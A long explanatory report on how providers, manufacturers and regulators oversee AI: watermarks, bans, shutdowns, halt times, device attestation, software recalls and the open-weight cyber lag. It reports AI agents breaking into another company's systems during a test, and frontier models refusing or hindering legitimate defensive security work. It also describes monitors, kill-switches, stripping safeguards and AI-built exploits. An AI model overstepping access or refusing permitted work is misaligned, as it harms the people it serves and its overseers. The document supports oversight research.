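Tracing can also begin with a text found in public. Newer Claude models add an invisible *watermark* to what they write, a statistical pattern that a detection tool can recognise. Anthropic introduced it to meet a European transparency code and gives regulators, police, journalists, researchers and others access to the tool. The watermark can indicate that Claude probably helped to write a forged letter, but it contains no information about the user, so an investigator would still need the provider's logs to find out who asked for the letter.

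### What a ban achieves

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The company found that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

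Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, but the Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. The methods that worked best relied on older tactics, such as using a plausible institution or placing an article in a real outlet. OpenAI could see the requests to ChatGPT, but it would have had to look beyond its own servers to learn about the research centre or where the articles appeared.

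A ban stops the accounts from using the model and makes the operators' work harder. It does not remove the articles, and the operators may return under new names or use a different model. Publishing the findings may have a longer-lasting benefit, because editors can then check whether they have printed work by the invented journalists.

Reports like this show that providers catch some campaigns, but not what share they catch. OpenAI can describe only the operations it has found, and it decides which of those to publish and in how much detail. A rise in reported operations could come from better detection, more misuse or a greater willingness to publish. An outside auditor could estimate the detection rate by running harmless test campaigns and counting how many the provider notices.

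### Turning a model off for everyone

The most drastic measure is to withdraw the model, which Anthropic had to do three days after it released Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, the US government sent the company an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers.

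Anthropic shut everyone out because it could not reliably restrict access by nationality in real time, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The company could turn the models off within hours, but it did not know enough about its users to turn them off for only some. Stricter identity checks would have allowed a narrower response, but would have required collecting citizenship records from a very large number of people.

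Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a jailbreak. It argued that the technique was narrow and that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It wrote that no company could release a new model under that standard. This is a strong objection if Anthropic's account of the evidence is complete, but outsiders could not judge whether it was, because the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

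Within three weeks of the government's order, Anthropic had turned Fable 5 off, added a safeguard against the reported technique and restored the service. Both models were back by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the safeguard, a new classifier, blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Customers who depended on Fable 5 had to do without it during the shutdown, although Anthropic's other models kept running.

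### How quickly a running job can stop

AI agents can work for hours without supervision, so the time it takes to stop one matters more than it did for a chatbot that answers a single question. It has three parts:

*time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt*

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's controls for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This figure covers only the third part of the formula, and it applies to OpenAI's own research jobs, not to ChatGPT or the agents customers run through the API.

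Deciding whether to halt a process can take much longer than halting it. OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test the previous month. The new rules require a process that triggers an alert to stop unless someone establishes within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds but 180,000 in 30 minutes. If the decision takes the full half hour, the halt accounts for only about 2 percent of the total, so a faster halt would add very little safety.

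OpenAI stops jobs automatically in the clearest cases. It trains models without an internet connection, and a training job ends if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet anyway. Stopping automatically is practical because a training job has no legitimate reason to be online, so false alarms should be rare. Such a rule would be much harder to write for a customer's agent, which may need the internet for its work.

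Detecting problems quickly has become more important as models have improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. To detect problems earlier, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before they act. A provider can read this reasoning even when it is hidden from the user. The extra monitoring uses about 20 percent more computing power, according to eWeek.

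By stopping the model's output, the provider can prevent an agent from issuing more commands, but a program the agent has already launched on a customer's computer may keep running. Only the customer can stop that program and clean up its effects.

### What a company that rents out hardware can see

Anthropic and OpenAI know which model they are running because they built it. A cloud company that rents out servers may not know what its customers run. Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, nevertheless argued that such companies could help governments to regulate advanced AI. They proposed four roles:

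- As *securers*, cloud companies protect the models and data on their machines from theft.
- As *record-keepers*, they keep information about who their customers are and how much computing power they use.
- As *verifiers*, they check whether customers' activities comply with the rules.
- As *enforcers*, they restrict or cut off customers who break them.

Together, these roles cover much of seeing, tracing, stopping and enforcing, but not correction, because a cloud company cannot repair a model that belongs to its customer.

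The proposal dates from when regulators were mainly concerned with training. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a cloud company can often recognise one from its size, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's data. Inference is harder to identify. OpenAI designed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and renting one such chip reveals little about what the customer is doing with it. Ansari makes the related point that identity checks suit a few large customers who book long training jobs better than a constant stream of small requests, many of which come from software.

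A cloud company could learn more by inspecting its customers' data, but many businesses rent servers on the understanding that it won't, and confidential computing makes inspection technically difficult. The company still knows who pays the bill and can shut down their servers, so it can act on a complaint about misuse even if it could not have discovered the misuse itself.

By contrast, a customer who uses Fable, a closed model, through Amazon, Google or Microsoft still has to accept Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring.

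### How ready these tools are

Ansari's September 2026 study is the most systematic attempt to rate tools for governing inference. Ansari sorts twenty tools into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale. The top rating, "currently deployable", means at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product. The second is for tools that need two to three more years of integration or expansion, and the third is for tools that need five to ten years of research. The lowest is for ideas that exist only in academic work. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

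Fifteen of the tools received the top rating, but it is easy to read too much into that. A provider that keeps billing records has the technology to trace misuse, even if nobody uses the records that way. The evidence comes from four companies' documents, which describe what a product is meant to do, not how often it fails.

The ratings also depend on individual judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty tools, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one point more strictly. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. That is reasonable for a first attempt, though seven tools are too few for a precise estimate.

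*Fine-tuning*, further training that changes a model's behaviour, can remove the safeguards inside a model, but controls outside it, such as account checks and separate classifiers, can survive. This is a strong reason to favour hosting, because a provider can let customers fine-tune a model on its servers and still screen what they do with it.

Ansari based the ratings on models that large commercial providers serve and did not rate local use separately. According to the study, the tools are less effective for models on consumer hardware and for open-weight models that run outside any provider's platform. A tool rated highest for a model in a data centre may not work at all when the same model runs on a laptop.

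## How can a manufacturer oversee the models inside devices it has sold?

Most of the AI on phones, computers and cars comes inside a product that its maker can still update or restrict. Microsoft Paint, the drawing program that comes with Windows, is a well-documented example. A laptop's owner can also download an open model and run it where no provider can update or restrict it.

### How Microsoft Paint checks and marks a local image

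Paint can turn a written prompt into a picture. On Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip designed for AI, the model that draws the picture runs on the computer itself. The software developer Xusheng Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, took the program apart and found that a local image still depends on Microsoft's servers. The process has five steps:

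1. Paint sends the prompt and the chosen style to a Microsoft server, which checks them for harmful content.
2. The server returns a revised prompt and two identifiers, one for the request and one for the watermark.
3. The computer's own chip generates the image.
4. Paint runs safety checks on the result and hides the watermark identifier in its pixels.
5. Paint sends the finished image to Microsoft, which signs a record of its origin, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag*.

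The 18-byte hidden message consists of a fixed first byte, the 16-byte identifier and a checksum that lets detection software identify most misreadings. Paint writes each of the 144 bits into the image at least three times, so the identifier can survive some damage. On a 512-by-512-pixel test image, the watermark changed 74 percent of the pixels, but too slightly for a person to notice.

Users can turn off the small Copilot logo that Paint adds to a corner of the image, but not the hidden mark. If the marking fails, Paint reports an error and produces no image. Microsoft's Photos app uses the same code but logs the failure and returns the image anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*.

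CyberInsider points out that the identifier appears to be unique to one generated image and does not name a device or a person. An investigator who finds a forged photograph could read the number but would need Microsoft's records to learn who requested the image. Microsoft probably has those records, because it requires users to sign in and collects user and device identifiers along with their prompts to prevent abuse. It does not state how long it keeps them, and Li examined only the software on the PC, not Microsoft's databases. Microsoft says it does not store the generated images, so it may be able to find the prompt behind a picture but not the picture itself.

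Paint also sends the identifier of the previous request with each new one, according to Office Watch. Microsoft can therefore put a user's prompts in order, which would help it recognise someone who keeps rewording a forbidden request until the filter lets it through. Repeated attempts to create harmful content can lead to automatic suspension. Microsoft can also change the filter for all users at once without updating their computers. It has nearly as much control over Paint as a provider has over a hosted model, but the same computer can run other image generators that have no such checks.

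In return, users lose some of the usual advantages of local AI. Microsoft still receives the prompt, and the feature stops working without an internet connection. Microsoft discloses the online filtering and the signed record of origin on its support pages, but its *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art* does not mention the identifier in the pixels.

Apple seems to have a much smaller role in each request. According to *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, Apple Intelligence adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, to edited photos, and users cannot turn it off. Nothing Apple has published suggests that a server checks each local prompt or issues a number for each picture. If no server does, the watermark can show that a photo was edited with AI, but it cannot be used to trace the person who edited it. Apple controls requests that stay on the phone through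 the operating system, including the model and safeguards it installs. This protects privacy better and works offline, but Apple would not notice a user who tried the same harmful request fifty times.

### Controls that work on the device

A drawing program can stop working when it is offline, but a car or a medical device often has to keep running. Its maker therefore needs controls that run on the device or take effect when it reconnects.

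| Control | What still works without a connection | What someone who holds the device may undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | The device still rejects software without the maker's signature | Delivery, by keeping the device offline so that a fix never arrives |
| Remote disabling | Nothing, unless the command has already arrived | Delivery of the command |
| Local content filter | The filter, with the rules from its last update | The filter itself, by altering the app around the model |
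| Event recorder | Recording, within the limits of its memory | The recorder, by damaging or withholding it |
| Delayed upload of logs | Storage of the logs until the device reconnects | The logs, by deleting them or never reconnecting |
| Attestation | Checks by another machine on the same site | The hardware that holds the keys, or sensors that the check does not cover |
| Expiring licence | The device's own check of the expiry date | The clock or the check itself |

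The maker signs each update file with a secret key, and the device can check the signature offline using the matching public key it already holds. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends signing the model's rules, prompts and configuration files as well. In its example, an attacker who raises a safety alarm's threshold from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch can cause an accident without changing any AI model.

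The Centre also advises makers to tie a model's encryption to the individual device, so that copied files are useless elsewhere. Encryption gives much less protection if the key is easy to find. Paint comes with four encrypted model files, but Li found the keys in the app's software and decrypted all four. A key that never leaves a protected chip is much harder to extract.

Event recorders in cars solve the narrower problem of preserving evidence of a crash. American rules have long required any recorder fitted to a car to keep about five seconds of data from before the impact. A rule from December 2024 lengthens this to 20 seconds. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, that extends the record from the last 150 metres to the last 600. The record includes speed and braking, but an investigator who wants to know why an AI model failed to brake also needs the model's logs.

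A 1-kilobyte record of the model's decisions, written ten times a second, takes up less than 1 GB a day, while video from a single camera at 5 megabits per second takes up 54 GB. A maker can therefore keep a continuous record of decisions but may have to limit video to the moments around unusual events. The Canadian Centre recommends that devices sign their logs, store them during an outage and send them later. The logs should cover the condition of the sensors and statistics about the model's outputs, as well as ordinary errors. The maker can use a signature to check whether someone has changed an entry, but not to recover a deleted one.

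A device has to respond by itself to faults that cannot wait for the maker. The Centre suggests that the device isolate itself, limit how often it acts or switch to a safe mode when its behaviour passes a set threshold. For lost or stolen devices, it recommends remote wiping and immediate withdrawal of their credentials. Withdrawing credentials is more dependable than wiping, because the maker can block them on its own servers even if the device never reconnects, though whoever has the device may still be able to use whatever runs locally.

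### Attestation and permission that expires

Apple uses attestation to prove what its servers are running. A manufacturer can also use it to require a customer's device to prove that it is in an approved state before it receives the key that decrypts a model. When the device starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of each layer of its software. A protected chip signs these fingerprints, and a separate computer, the verifier, compares them with an approved list. If they match, the verifier releases the key.

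Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, from September 2026, explains why this is not enough. An approved computer can load a tampered model, and a genuine model can run on a compromised computer. Microsoft therefore also asks for evidence of *provenance*, a record of where the model and its other files came from and which system built them. The checks also have to cover the graphics or AI chip, because otherwise someone who controls the machine may be able to read the weights once they are decrypted for use.

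Because a device can change after it passes the check, Microsoft treats the release as a renewable lease, which ends when new evidence no longer matches the approved state. A maker could similarly give a model a licence that expires even if the device is offline. If a device renews a seven-day licence whenever it connects, an owner who disconnects it just after a renewal can run the model for up to seven more days, whatever the maker decides in the meantime. A one-day licence would reduce that to one day but would lock out a field worker who spends two days without coverage. The right length depends on whether it is worse for a model to keep running after the maker wants it stopped or for a legitimate user to lose access. In a car or a medical device, the licence should never expire in the middle of a task.

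Even perfect attestation proves only which software is running, and approved software can still do harm. For example, hidden instructions in a document may lead an AI agent to misuse its access (*prompt injection*). Microsoft's approach is to put an ordinary program between the model and anything it can act on. The program allows only a fixed list of actions and limits how often the model can take them. In a robot, for instance, it would block any command to move an arm faster than a set limit. This works offline and does not depend on the model behaving well. But it cannot make every permitted action safe, so Microsoft recommends separate approval or a physical safeguard for actions that people cannot undo.

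### What researchers have and have not defended

The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues lists 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences in its detailed count. That makes 61, but its introduction gives the total as 71. Of the 44 papers on defences, 27 are about protecting the developer's intellectual property and 10 are about protecting private data. Only three are about *integrity*, which means preventing someone from altering what the model does, and another three are about physical attacks.

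Preventing theft helps oversight because a manufacturer cannot control a copied model. But oversight also requires protecting the model and the software around it from tampering, since a filter is useless if the owner can change it. One attack in the review could alter the models in 54 of the 116 Android apps researchers examined. Another interfered with the software that prepares data for the model, and succeeded in about 82 percent of 320 apps.

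Six of the review's 17 attack papers covered *adversarial attacks*, in which someone designs an input to make the model misread it, but the review found no papers on defending against them. Researchers elsewhere have worked on such defences for years, and the review's search terms may have missed their papers. Still, the gap matters for cars and drones, because an attacker can place a misleading pattern in front of a camera without touching the device. Attestation would not detect this attack, because the software is exactly what the maker installed.

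Only five of the defence papers, all from 2024 or 2025, cover language models. One, CoreGuard, scrambles the order of a model's weights so that the model produces nonsense unless the device contains an authorised component. Such methods are promising, but most of the papers tested older image classifiers, so there is much less evidence about how well they protect the assistants now on phones.

### How long a correction takes

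A manufacturer that finds a fault still has to get the fix onto the devices. A useful measure is how long it takes for a given share of them, such as 90 percent, to run the corrected software. This time depends heavily on who owns the devices.

Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can update them without anyone's permission. In autumn 2025, some of its cars stopped for school buses but drove on while the buses still had their lights flashing or their stop arms out. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces the fault to software that Waymo released on 20 August and replaced from 5 November. All 3,067 affected cars had the new version by 17 November, 12 days after the update began, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The faulty software had been in use for 77 days before Waymo began replacing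 it.

For a fleet like Waymo's, an official recall documents a repair that has already happened. Waymo filed its recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, on 10 December, when every car already had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Installing an update everywhere does not prove that it works. School officials in Austin, Texas, reported at least three more violations after the fleet-wide update, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Robot Report found that the school district had listed 19 incidents in a letter, five of them after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, and on 24 November NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it had done so (Topka, 2025,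 *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). An operator can impose such a restriction before engineers have found a fix, which is a major advantage of central control.

Waymo seems to have restricted its cars in this way in a later case involving construction zones on freeways. The first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* predates the software fix, and its entry for new vehicles referred to their latest "scope of operation". According to the updated report, the software update began on 16 June 2026, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. The rollout took 13 days, almost the same as for the school bus fix.

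Phones take much longer to update because their owners decide when to install updates, and some never do. Apple's adoption figures, which cover devices that use its App Store, give an idea of the difference.

| Software | Devices | Share updated | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's school bus fix | 3,067 robotaxis | 100 percent | 12 days |
| iOS 18 | iPhones | 68 percent | About 4 months |
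| iOS 18 | iPhones | 82 percent | Almost 9 months |

Waymo therefore passed the 90 percent mark in less than two weeks, while Apple had not reached it after almost nine months. Android phones update even more slowly because each manufacturer adapts the system to its own phones. According to Google, less than 5 percent of Android devices ran Android 15 about half a year after its release. The comparison somewhat understates how quickly phones can be updated, since many people postpone a large yearly upgrade but install a small security fix. Companies can also update some apps and AI models separately from the operating system.

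Unpatched devices matter more for some faults than for others. If a faulty model gives bad medical advice, correcting it on 82 percent of phones prevents most of the harm. If the fault lets people get around a safety filter, anyone who wants to exploit it can refuse the update.

Privately owned cars fall between robotaxis and phones. Tesla can update its customers' cars quickly, but the customers still have a say in what the software does. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add safeguards to Autopilot, its driver assistance system, and delivered the fix over the air. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry four months later into whether the fix was adequate, after more crashes in cars that had received it. NHTSA noted that part of the fix took effect only if the owner chose it, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

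### When someone else uses the controls

Any channel that lets a maker correct or stop a device also gives whoever controls the channel power over the device. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They could cut its power from miles away. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles, mostly to install new software.

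The manufacturer itself may also be the concern. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, tested two electric buses in an underground facility where it could isolate them from outside signals. One came from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access included the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The older VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air.

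Ruter reported that Yutong could access the bus remotely, but found no evidence that it had misused this ability. The cameras on the bus were not connected to the internet. Yutong said that it follows the laws of the countries where its vehicles operate and uses their data only for maintenance and improvement. In Denmark, the transport company Movia began investigating the same risk for its 469 Chinese-made electric buses, 262 of them from Yutong. Movia argued that the problem is not specific to Chinese buses, because many kinds of vehicles and devices have similar remote access. Movia is right about the technology, but the risk also depends on which government could put pressure on the manufacturer.

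The risk with the buses did not depend on an onboard AI model. A robotaxi's maker has at least as much power, because an update can change how the car drives as well as whether it starts.

An operator can remove the danger by disconnecting the vehicle, but then it also stops receiving corrections. Ruter instead planned stricter security requirements for future purchases and a way to delay incoming updates so that it could inspect them first. Inspection is harder when the update is an AI model. An inspector can verify who signed a file of several billion weights, but cannot tell from the weights how the new version will behave, and has to test it.

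Dividing control may be a better safeguard. A bus could require two signatures on every update, one from the manufacturer and one from the operator, so that neither a hacked manufacturer nor a careless operator could install one alone. The software could also reject dangerous commands, such as cutting power at speed, whoever sends them. Another option is to limit how many vehicles can be stopped in an hour. If a fleet of 3,000 cars accepts stop commands for no more than 5 percent of its vehicles an hour, an attacker could stop only 150 cars in the first hour, giving the operator time to respond. The same limit would be dangerous if every car had a serious fault, because the operator would need 20 hours to take the whole fleet off the road.

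## What oversight is left when anyone can download and run the model?

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer, no outside party can delay its updates or send it a correction. The user decides whether to keep logs, which version to run and whether to leave the safety training in place. With buses that receive updates from their manufacturer, a transport company that distrusts the manufacturer can delay the updates, and the manufacturer can still send a correction when something goes wrong.

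### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls it would have over a hosted service. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this loss is permanent. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

A model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, so it comes with the download, but anyone who has the weights can change them. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It judged the model potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who host such a model can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. The House Homeland Security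 Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's next model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

Copies are also hard to find. The Committee compares Chinese open models with the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. An inspector can find a radio on a mobile tower, but a company can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

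| Part of oversight | What the developer loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Logs of requests and answers | Tests before release, and the logs of companies that host the model for others |
| Tracing | Account records | Evidence on the victim's systems, and payment records for rented servers |
| Stopping | Bans and withdrawal | Removal from download sites, and defences at the target |
| Correcting | Updates that reach every user | A new version that users may ignore, and repairs to whatever the model can attack |
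| Enforcing | The power to shut out rule-breakers | Prosecution and lawsuits over the harm itself |

### Tests and training data

A release is permanent, so the developer has to look for dangerous abilities beforehand, including any that might appear after someone tampers with the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b in 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well.

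That last comparison matters if the developer judges a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model no more dangerous than those already available adds little risk. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10 percent, the total would be about 2.6 times the original level (1.1¹⁰), although each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

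Outside testers often start too late to influence the decision to release a model. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release. In August, Z.ai postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, it worked on safety controls and gave selected security partners access. The access probably helped more than the controls, because a partner can fix a flaw permanently, while Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify the published model.

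A longer-lasting safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out text relevant to biological threats. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than related studies had tried. Further training on harmless text, which can weaken other safeguards, did not restore the knowledge either. However, a group with enough money and suitable data could train for longer, and a model that lacks a fact may still be able to use a document that contains it.

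Filtering also suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out specialised virology papers without making the model much worse at office work, but the skill of finding flaws in software overlaps heavily with the skill of writing software. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, so it is unlikely to have wanted to filter that ability out. Research on open-weight safety is at an early stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, from training data to monitoring how models spread, and finds little work on safety tools made for open-weight models.

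### Hosts, download sites and the police

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company and never download them. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to models on many companies' servers. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models by volume had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. Such hosts can keep logs and ban customers even though the model's developer cannot. This oversight works on businesses that want to comply and on careless criminals, but a careful criminal can run the model on a private machine.

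A download site such as Hugging Face can refuse to host a model or remove it later, which deters casual users but does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

The police can still investigate the crime. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer security, powered by a DeepSeek model. Axios mentions that researchers at the security company Dream identified open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In both cases people identified the attackers' tools, so an attack can leave evidence of the AI behind it even without a provider's logs. But they learnt this after the damage, and knowing which model an attacker used does little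 to identify the attacker. DeepSeek also offers its models online, so the Korean case does not show that a ban on downloads would have prevented the attack.

### How far open models lag in cybersecurity

Since it is hard to stop people using a published model, defenders need to know how soon such models will match today's best closed ones. Three organisations have measured this lag for cybersecurity, and it differs from the roughly four-month lag in general ability.

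| Who measured it | Open-weight models | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, and it matched closed models released four months earlier. A longer test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and none includes defenders who fight back. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

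The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, comes from an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 suggest a much shorter lag. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests how well a model can find known flaws. That put GLM-5.3 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both only a few months old. Epoch AI's figure is the better guide, because a developer's choice of test can favor its own model, and because the public version of Fable 5 sent many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, which may have lowered Fable 5's score.

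### The Firefox test

Epoch AI also tested what GLM-5.3 could do against real software. Developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. This *patch gap* is an old weakness, but exploiting it used to take scarce expertise and a lot of time.

GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It ran in an offline test environment and worked from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack was a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. Firefox has more than 200 million users. The same approach failed against Chrome, though Epoch AI thinks a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

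The test shows that the expensive step of such an attack is now cheap for anyone who has the weights. It does not show how many computers the attack would reach, because a real attacker would still have to lure people to the page before the fix arrived.

Anthropic had found something similar in its closed models a few months earlier. Working from 18 Firefox fixes, Claude Mythos Preview built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. The two tests used different fixes and had different goals, so they don't measure the lag precisely. But Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview to selected defenders, an option Z.ai gave up for GLM-5.3 when it published the weights.

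### Is the lag long enough to prepare?

AISI calls the lag "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without the safeguards. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first.

For an existing flaw, preparation succeeds if

*lag > time to find the flaw + time to write a fix + time to install it*

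AI has made finding flaws much faster. Z.ai reports that its GLM models have found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity. Installing the fixes takes longer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that organisations often have to test whether a fix will crash their systems before installing it, and that many fixes require downtime. A lag of six months is ample for an operator such as Waymo, which can update its whole fleet within two weeks. Phone owners can take much longer, and updates to routers and hospital equipment may take longer still.

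Most defenders also get less than the full period. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights were due at the end of August. Organisations outside Anthropic's selected group had to wait for Fable 5 on 9 June, about eleven weeks before the weights were due. The government's order then made Fable 5 unavailable for almost three of those weeks, and its cybersecurity safeguards hindered some defensive work. A hospital outside the selected group therefore had little time to prepare, even if the lag between the models was six months.

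Preparation time helps even less with the patch gap, because every new fix can reveal a new flaw, and a browser maker can't repair a flaw before anyone has discovered it. But it can use the time to change its process, so that it delivers fixes sooner after publishing them or publishes the details only once most users have the fix. Anthropic also advises deploying patches faster.

The lag may be shrinking, but this is less certain than some of the political debate suggests. AISI's two measurements indicate that it narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's October figure is no shorter than AISI's July figure, but the two organisations used different tests, so this does not show that the trend has stopped. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete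 exploits about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Five months is close enough to six or seven that defenders should plan for five.

People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more once the abilities are public. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American frontier models made them refuse to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both are probably right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work overnight and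 most hospitals don't.

### What the biology trial can and cannot show

An attacker in biology needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so a model's test scores are a poor guide to the danger. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore tested people in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers chose a type of virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes.

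Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

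So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Participants also had an advantage over a real attacker, who would have to obtain the fully equipped laboratory they were given. But they were novices, and people with some university training in biology can ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes.

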